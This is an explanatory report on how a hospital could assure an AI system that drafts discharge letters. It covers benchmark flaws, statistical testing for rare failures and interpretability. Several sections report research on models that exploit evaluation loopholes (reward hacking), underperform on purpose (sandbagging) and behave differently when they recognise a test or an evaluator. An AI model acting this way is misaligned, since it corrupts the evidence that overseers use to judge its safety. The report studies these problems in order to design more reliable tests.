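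Bean and colleagues also applied their list to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of school maths, but less clear as evidence of "logical reasoning". Assurers should watch for similar claims that go beyond what a test measures, such as when a supplier presents a score on medical exam questions as evidence that a model is safe on a hospital ward.

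### Leaked questions and wrong answers

A language model's training data may include any test question posted on the internet. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues consider this a likely sign of contamination.

METR's time-horizon tasks have the same weakness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. HCAST supplied 97 of the original suite's 170 tasks. This could matter a good deal, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by roughly 40% when METR left out publicly available tasks. The public tasks may differ from the rest in other ways, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

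If a third of the hospital's test records had leaked into the model's training data and the model got all of those right, the measured rate of omissions would be a third too low. Private records are much safer than published ones, provided the contract forbids the supplier from training on what the hospital sends.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once the standard test of general knowledge, contain errors. A model therefore can't score much above 93% without cheating. For the hospital, the more dangerous error is a reaction that the clinicians overlooked and left off their list, because a letter that also omits it will pass. If the lists were wrong for just 1% of records, those mistakes would outnumber the failures the hospital is looking for by a hundred to one. Two clinicians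 should therefore make the lists independently and settle their differences before anyone sees the model's letters.

### Good marks for bad letters

A model can sometimes score well without doing the job. Suppose the marking program only checks whether each letter names the drug the patient is allergic to. A model that ended every letter with "possible sensitivity to penicillins, sulphonamides, aspirin and codeine" would pass on nearly every record, but doctors would soon learn to skip that line. The hospital therefore has to count the allergies a letter invents as well as those it omits.

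This can happen without developers intending it, because training that rewards high scores can also reward exploiting loopholes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Related behaviour can appear in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One kind, which they call "calculator hacking", occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies what its training rewarded instead of what its developers wanted. Testers tend to study failures, but they also need to read a sample of the successes, since any exploits will be among them.

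### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

Most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. Lee notes that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well.

METR itself listed several such differences between its tasks and real work. Witkin begins his critique with them but thinks the bigger problem is METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. In METR's original suite, no other agents are involved, the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. METR also scored the longer tasks for "messiness". The models in the 2025 paper did much worse on the messier half, which most resembled real work, and none succeeded on more than 30% of it. Messy tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as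 length, so this doesn't isolate the effect of mess.

The hospital's claim is about single mistakes, so a benchmark on which a model can score well despite making them is poor evidence for it. The hospital's own tests can also be tidier than real notes. A clinician who has time to write test notes carefully will probably finish her sentences and spell drug names correctly. Real notes contain half-finished entries and paragraphs copied from the previous admission, and some contradict one another.

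### Why a low score is weak evidence of incapacity

A high score shows that a model can do the test tasks, provided the items did not leak and the marking is sound. A low score is weaker evidence, because the model might have done the tasks in a different setup. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and it can change scores substantially. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra reached a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only in the setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

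*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts that elicit an ability well in one model can do hardly better than chance in another. The number of attempts also matters. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the best results came from outputs the model rarely produced, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one try. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

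The hospital's security team wants to argue that no outside AI agent could break into the records network. A few failed attempts by testers with a basic setup are weak evidence for this, because an attacker can try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. To support the argument, the team should report how much effort the testers made, which tools they gave the model, and whether the results were still improving when they stopped.

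The allergy claim is different because it concerns what one configuration does, not what the model could do at its best. If the hospital's instructions bring out only part of the model's ability, the low score correctly describes the system patients would get. The danger is that a supplier reports a high score from a better setup than the hospital will use.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may change how the model behaves. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators saw signs of it in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

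Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked directly, the results don't show how often they consider whether they are being tested when unprompted.

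Models may also be recognising the format of a test instead of its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download, and 24 of them did better than chance at telling tests from real requests. It then used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing.

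A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on how often behaviour changes is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers, and found that the bias fell in almost all the models tested when a note in each prompt said it was part of an evaluation. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied.

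The direction of the effect also varies. In a pilot reported in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) presented each of 20 requests as a safety evaluation, as a live user's message or without context. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 11.8 percentage points more often when requests were presented as an evaluation than when they had no context. Three other models refused less often when requests were presented as an evaluation than as a live user's message. Most of the contrast between model families disappeared when a different model judged the answers, so the choice of judge may explain part of the result.

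Nayan and colleagues found that two opposite messages had similar effects. Telling models that the situation was real lowered their compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 points on average, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8 points. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful. A model's ability to recognise tests also poorly predicted most of the researchers' other measures, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant.

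Testers cannot rely on a model to mention that it has noticed the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, a 7% gap in coding style remained.

These experiments measured refusals, bias and coding style, so they don't show whether a model reads medical notes more carefully during a test. The hospital's test mainly measures ability, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites work suggesting that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to ability tests. The risk to the allergy results is therefore probably modest, but it is easy to reduce. The hospital can start by removing obvious clues, such as a patient called "Test Patient 14" who was born on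 1 January 1900.

Telling the model that the patients are real probably won't convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were talking to real users still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. Realistic details may not convince the model either, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. For example, a patient who reacts to nine unrelated drugs may look like a test case even if the record is on the hospital's own letterhead.

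### When a model recognises the person

Models can also adapt to the apparent identity of the user. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities through details such as an email address and a short file of notes. The identities came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude's tasks were unrelated to the user's identity: predicting what it would do in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer or handling a borderline request.

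The average effects were small. Claude's confidence in its predicted choice was 1.4 points lower with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades for answers were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were larger for a few individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower. The same identity lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from several developers, and the drop was significant in 16.

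Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of the main trials. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Scientific American that in newer models such recognition is "no longer visible", according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A shift of one or two points in stated confidence would hardly matter to a discharge letter, and nobody has shown that a user's identity affects how well a model finds allergies. But an outside assessor who logs in with an AI safety organisation's email address is testing under conditions that no nurse will reproduce. The hospital can remove this difference by running its tests from an ordinary ward account.

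### Replaying real cases

In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't help to anticipate new problems. Williams and colleagues partly address this objection by testing a model that OpenAI has not yet released on old conversations. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and use a grading model to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

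Replayed conversations looked much less like tests, and models showed signs of evaluation awareness in them at about the same rate as in real use. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). In one case, however, the replay predicted 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, when the actual rate was about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved.

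The hospital can do something similar with last month's discharges, if its privacy rules and contract allow it. The candidate system drafts a letter for each patient, nobody sends it, and clinicians check its allergy information against the full record. The hospital should use the same software and templates as the wards, because OpenAI's experience suggests that small differences in these can make the prediction inaccurate. The hospital still needs constructed records to test for rare dangers that were absent from last month's cases.

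### What rankings can support

Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test can rank models correctly even if nobody knows exactly what the scores mean. Lee notes that when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the model was clearly better than its predecessors, although it was hard to say by how much. Different benchmarks also agree to a useful degree. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many of them into a single scale of ability, which would make little sense if each test ranked the models differently.

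Witkin argues that the human times behind METR's chart are much too long, partly because the people METR timed were often unfamiliar with the work. On a sample of problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster. METR replies that the conclusion about rapid growth would hold even if the absolute figures were wrong by a factor of ten.

METR is right if all the human times are too long by the same factor. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 10 minutes and a new one has a horizon of 300 minutes, 30 times as long. If every human time is five times too long, the true horizons are 2 and 60 minutes, and the ratio is still 30. But if only the long tasks have inflated times, the true horizons are 10 and 60 minutes, and the ratio falls to 6. The new model ranks above the old one in both cases. Witkin thinks the second case is likelier, because expertise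 probably saves more time on long tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in the human times barely changed the doubling time. This answers part of the objection, but not the part about leaked solutions.

Benchmarks that all use clean, automatically marked tasks can agree with one another and still be wrong about messy work. Rankings can also fail for particular kinds of behaviour. Williams and colleagues looked at misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half between one model and the next. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The replay method was right 92% of the time on the same categories.

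Rankings therefore help most with comparative claims. The hospital can use them to choose which suppliers to test, or as one reason to expect that a new version is no worse than the old one. They can also help with an absolute claim if the hospital has data linking test scores to failure rates in use. Suppose the present version has missed 2 allergies in 30,000 letters, and past changes in the score on some test have matched changes in omissions on the wards. A better score for the new version is then some evidence that its rate of missed allergies will stay below 1 in 10,000. Without such data, the top-ranked model could have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

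### Questions to ask about a supplier's score

Suppose a supplier tells the hospital that its model produced complete summaries for 970 of 1,000 hospital stays, or 97%, and beat four competitors. The hospital could go through these questions in order, with answers like the invented ones here:

1. What does the score count? Another model judged whether each summary contained "all important information". The supplier has no separate figure for allergies, and many of the patients had none.
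2. Which configuration earned it? The supplier used its newest version and kept the best of three drafts. The hospital would use an older version and get one draft, so the score describes a different system.
3. Do the records resemble those on the wards? They came from American intensive care units, where the notes are longer and the staff use other brand names. The hospital needs results from general medical wards.
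4. Could the model have seen them before? The records and reference summaries have been online since 2023. The supplier has not checked its training data, so the hospital should assume that it could.
5. Who decided what was right? The judge had no list of facts to look for. Since model judges have missed most planted omissions in clinical notes, some of the 970 passes are probably wrong.
6. Could a bad summary pass? The judge took no marks off for length or for invented facts. A model could do well by copying most of the record into the letter.
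7. Would the model behave the same way in real use? Every prompt began with "Benchmark case". Replaying some of the hospital's own discharges without that line would help to find out.
8. How precise is the result? The supplier gives no margin of error and doesn't know how many of the patients had a drug allergy, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for allergies from it.
9. What is the strongest claim that the score supports? It gives the hospital a reason to include this model in its own trial, if the four competitors had the same setup and number of drafts. It does not support 1 in 10,000, or any other figure for missed allergies.

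The hospital should also ask for the individual results. The 30 failures would show what kinds of information the model leaves out. Clinicians should then compare a sample of the 970 passes with the original records, starting with patients who had a drug allergy.

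## Turning test results into a failure rate

If a test on 500 of the hospital's own records finds no omissions, it supports only the claim that fewer than about 1 letter in 170 has an omission. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs nearly 30,000 letters without an omission. Both figures come from a calculation that applies to anything that either works or fails on each use.

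### Counting letters without an omission

Suppose the system omits an allergy from a share *p* of its letters. The chance that one letter is fine is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independently chosen letters are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a system that only just misses its target to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

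For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, *n* is 29,956. Passing that many tests without a failure gives 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass them all at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely a good system was before the test.

Most of those letters cannot fail, because the patient has no allergy to omit. If one patient in ten has a recorded allergy, the hospital can sample only those patients and test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 letters. It has to know the share fairly well, because if the share is really one in eight, it needs 3,744 letters. It also has to look for these patients in the notes as well as the allergy field, or it will leave out those whose allergies the model is most likely to miss.

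An imperfect judge raises the number of letters needed. If the judge catches 90% of omissions, the test records failures at a rate of only 0.9*p*, and the hospital needs about 33,300 letters instead of 29,956. With a judge that catches 36.9%, the best result in the study of planted omissions in clinical notes, it would need about 81,200. This correction assumes that the judge misses omissions at random. If the judge never recognises one kind of omission, testing more letters will not reveal it.

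One omission changes the result a good deal. With *k* omissions in *n* letters, the highest failure rate that the result still supports at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{\,i}(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Omissions found | Letters needed to support 1 in 10,000 | What 30,000 letters support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 1 in 6,300 |
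| 2 | about 63,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 1 in 2,900 |

The hospital should choose its row before it starts. If it plans to test 29,956 letters but extends the test to 47,400 when it finds one omission, a system whose failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 letters has about a 7.6% chance of passing, because the system gets two attempts.

A good system can also fail the test. A system that omits an allergy once in 20,000 letters, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 letters without an omission. Even a system ten times as good as required has only a 74% chance of passing, which rises to 92% if the test is instead planned for 47,400 letters with one omission allowed.

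### Limits that apply to all software

The formula does not depend on what is inside the system, so it applies equally to neural networks and hand-written programs. Engineers of conventional software had already faced its consequences by 1993, when *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a NASA-style requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

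Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In their example, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*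 that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

A hospital would have the same problem if it multiplied two error rates. Suppose the model omits an allergy from 1 in 1,000 drafts, and a second model catches 90% of planted omissions. Multiplying the error rates gives 1 uncaught omission in 10,000 drafts. If the second model catches only half of the first model's real omissions, because both struggle with the same notes, the true rate is 1 in 2,000, so the hospital has to test the two models together.

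*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND report cited neither of the 1993 papers, though it reached the same conclusion as both. He did not consider the report's questions or calculations dated.

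The hospital's target is far less extreme, and Butler and Finelli's analysis shows why it is within reach. They found that testing becomes feasible for a system that people use rarely but testers can run quickly. A hospital that discharges 100 patients a day would need 300 days to write 30,000 letters, but the model could draft them from old records much faster. Checking the drafts would be slower, at perhaps five minutes a letter. Clinicians would need 2,500 hours to check all 30,000, or about 250 hours to check only the 2,995 letters about patients with allergies.

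Even so, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is demanding. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act.

### What conventional assurance adds

The formula treats all software alike, so conventional software's advantage comes from what engineers know before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby's airliner example relied on this knowledge and on a staged introduction. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares the more than 62 million flights flown by the Airbus A320 family with the flight tests before an aircraft's certification, which might number about 1,000. Prior knowledge and staged introduction have to make up for this difference. With a staged introduction, the tests only have to support the first six months with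 a small fleet.

The hospital has no comparable starting point. Nobody can be 95% confident that a language model is free of faults when it visibly makes mistakes, and the usual grounds for such confidence (simplicity, requirements and proofs) are missing. Testing therefore has to supply nearly all the evidence for the model's part of the task.

However, conventional evidence is weaker than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all *n* past projects. If engineers know nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes in a row still leave a one-in-ten chance of failure on the next project. They also quote the aviation software standard of the time, which omitted numerical failure rates because no method could establish them with enough confidence. Airliner software has since had a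 very good record, but nobody could have measured its failure rate in advance.

### When the formula stops working

The calculation needs test cases drawn independently from the operating profile, a system that doesn't change, and a sound oracle. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that a test set cannot be "representative" unless somebody has described how to draw one random case from real use. For the hospital, that might be "every discharge from the six general medical wards last month, each with the same chance of selection". The paper also warns against using one fixed test set for certification, because developers will eventually learn what is in it and train for it.

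Even a perfect random sample reflects only the mix of cases when it was drawn. Suppose 95% of records are easy, with one omission in 20,000 letters, and 5% are hard, with one in 1,000. The overall rate is just under 1 in 10,000. If a new ward doubles the share of hard records to 10%, the rate rises to about 1 in 6,900, although the model has not changed. The hospital can limit the effect of this kind of distribution shift by reporting the rate for each type of record and watching how the mix changes.

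Clustering makes a test look larger than it is. Running 3,000 records ten times each produces 30,000 letters, but if the model's mistakes depend mainly on the record, the hospital learns little more than it would from 3,000 letters, one per record. Including several admissions of the same patient, or several notes copied from one template, causes the same problem.

Benchmark scores have this weakness too, and most come without any margin of error. The simplest margin, for a score *s* on *n* questions, is

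$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For the supplier that reported 970 complete summaries out of 1,000, this gives 1.1 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to correct such margins for related questions and how to calculate the number of questions a comparison needs. *evalci* (2026), a software library that makes these methods easier to use, cites Miller's finding that the corrected margins can be more than three times as wide. A margin three times as wide would be over 3 points for the supplier. Tripling the margin is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent cases, so 30,000 letters with clustering that severe would support a claimed failure rate of only about 1 in 1,100.

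The simple margin is also useless when the test finds no failures, because *s* is then 1 and the margin is zero, as though the hospital had proved that the system never fails. When failures are rare, the hospital has to use the exact formula.

Some newer methods don't assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are related. This helps with runs of similar cases, but it can't make up for kinds of record missing from the sample.

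Repairs, like updates, break the assumption that the system is stable. Suppose the hospital finds an omission at letter 5,000 and rewrites its instructions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work in which Littlewood and Wright recommend keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assuming that the repair changed nothing. This is stricter than starting again from zero. By the table above, the hospital would need about 42,400 more letters instead of 29,956. Assuming no change is a reasonable worst case for one corrected line of code, but it is too generous for a model that the supplier has fine-tuned, because the new version could be worse than the old one on any record. The hospital would have to start again with the new version, and would need further argument to treat the old successes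 as evidence for it.

Attackers do not choose their inputs at random. If one possible wording in a billion makes the model omit an allergy, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Nessler and colleagues conclude that a test on random prompts does not predict how a system performs against someone searching for a bad output. The same applies to a backdoor. The claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore covers only ordinary use, and security needs separate evidence.

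### Carrying evidence over from earlier versions

If the hospital had to find 30,000 new letters for every change, it would probably never change anything. Bayesian methods let it use what it already knows. They start from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before the test, and revise it as results come in. But nobody has a well-founded opinion about every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to driverless cars, requires only a partial belief from the assessor. It then takes the least favourable result from all the priors that fit this belief.

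Suppose the hospital has a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, where *ε* is better than its target *p*. The worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and everything else just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* letters without an omission, the probability that the system meets the target is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

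If the hospital starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 50,000, it needs about 9,300 clean letters to become 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. It needs about 19,500 if it starts out 80% confident, and about 36,800 if it starts out 50% confident. The last figure is more than the ordinary formula requires, though 95% confidence doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two methods. The method saves work only for people who already have good reasons to trust the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) likewise finds that prior knowledge helps most when a car's design gives strong grounds, before road testing, to expect it to be safe.

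An earlier version's record could supply some of that confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a new operating domain that is probably no harder than the old one. The paper proposes counting part of the old evidence, whereas engineers usually reuse all of it or none. Very roughly, if the hospital had 40,000 clean letters from its medical wards and counted them at half their value for the surgical wards, it would need about 10,000 clean surgical letters instead of 30,000.

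*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended this reasoning to vehicles whose software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software.

This argument depends on the belief that the new version is no worse. That may be easy to defend when the only change is a reworded instruction about layout, but when the model itself is new, it is most of what the hospital is trying to find out. Running both versions on the same records gives some evidence, though only the records where their results differ help show which is better. Suppose the new version alone omits an allergy in eight records and the old one alone in two. Two equally good versions would produce a split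 at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the hospital cannot rule out chance, but it cannot comfortably claim that the new version is no worse either.

A staged introduction requires less evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives *n*/(*n* + *m*) as the chance that the next *m* letters will all be clean after *n* clean ones. After 3,000 clean letters, the hospital can be about 91% confident that the next 300 will all be clean. It could therefore begin with one ward, have clinicians check every letter, and expand as the record grows.

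### Extrapolating to rare failures

Another approach is to look for signs of failures that have not happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer, which it calls the prompt's elicitation probability. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in one run may still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one in the next. The paper estimates this chance either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words.

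They convert each elicitation probability *q* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *q*). Among the riskiest prompts, the share *S* of prompts that score above *ψ* then falls in a predictable way:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Because this is a straight line, the method fits it to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be among many more. In one set of experiments, the method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried in those experiments, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. No test extended the line to more than about a thousand times the original number of prompts.

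The hospital could have the model draft 100 letters for each of 1,000 patients with allergies and look for records where it sometimes omits the allergy. This could reveal records at risk of failure even if a single letter for each patient had looked perfect. But if a failure-rate forecast based on these results is off by a factor of ten, the hospital could mistake a rate of 1 in 1,000 for 1 in 10,000. The forecast is therefore more reliable as a warning about a system than as evidence that the system is safe.

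It also assumes that future records resemble the tested ones and that nobody adapts their inputs to the model. If a nurse's idiom appears in one allergy record in 1,000 and causes an omission every time, it alone would produce as many omissions as the hospital allows. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 tested records contains the idiom, and the scores on other records may give no sign of the problem.

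### Driverless cars and evidence from service

Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The successor to that project, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American urban areas. Its safety page compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
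|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The company did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data.

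This is strong evidence about injuries, and it fits Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a few million miles could be enough, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is just short of the 275 million miles that would be needed even with no deaths. The comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the data include almost no driving in snow.

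Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few for each version. Before a new release goes on the road, Waymo uses other methods, described in its safety case, to decide whether it is safe enough. The pooled mileage therefore shows that a long series of versions has been safe on the whole, and gives some reason to trust the process that approved them, but it can't show that the latest update is as safe as the rest. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists updates first among the threats to such arguments, since each one may invalidate earlier experience. He also points out that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their cars look good. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. This comparison is suited to testing whether the cars are safer than current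 drivers overall, but not whether they are as safe as a careful driver.

The hospital could also build up evidence in service, but an omitted allergy is easier to miss than a crash because it usually harms nobody. A year without complaints is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate unless clinicians check all the letters, or a random sample of them, against the full records. At 100 checked letters a day, the hospital would reach 30,000 in ten months. If the supplier withdrew the version after six months, the hospital would have checked only about 18,000 letters, which would support a failure rate of 1 in 6,000 if none contained a failure. Ten hospitals running the same configuration could pool their checks and reach 30,000 in a month, provided their patients and notes were similar enough to count as one operating profile.

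## Using explanations of a model's workings as evidence

The hospital would learn a lot from 30,000 clean letters about records like the ones it sampled, but little about a nurse's idiom that none of them contained. With ordinary software, engineers can partly fill this gap by reading the code. If a program copies allergies with a loop that treats every entry alike, an engineer can be confident it will copy the 51st entry, even if no test had more than 50. Assurers would like to argue this way about AI models, especially since Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

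Nobody can read a model's weights like code, so researchers use other methods to explain how a model works. They score how much each part of the input affected the output, try to trace the computation inside the network, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

### What an explanation has to get right

Suppose the supplier tells the hospital that one part of the model recognises bad reactions to drugs and another part copies the drug's name into the letter. This would support the allergy claim only if the explanation is:

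- faithful, meaning that the model really works this way and doesn't, for example, infer the allergy from an unusual antibiotic;
- complete enough for the claim, because if another part of the network shortens long letters by dropping items, the explanation can be true and the allergy can still go missing;
- still true of the version in use, which the supplier has to check again after any fine-tuning.

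An explanation of a model's workings can sound convincing and still be poor evidence. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI researchers are making similar mistakes. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and testing it against rival explanations. An assurer can at least ask what the same method reports for an untrained network.

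### Scores for each part of the input

An importance score is a number that represents how much one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a blood-test result, contributed to the output. For a picture, the scores form a map of the pixels that the network supposedly relied on. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly.

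Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even after all the weights had been replaced.

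They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which left no real link between picture and label to explain. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, much as an edge detector would without any network. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, could also produce misleading maps. In the test with random weights, people could still make out a bird in its maps after several layers had been randomised, although the plus and minus signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones.

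*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained two objects and only one decided the label, Guided BackProp passed too. Whether a method passes on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on medical notes.

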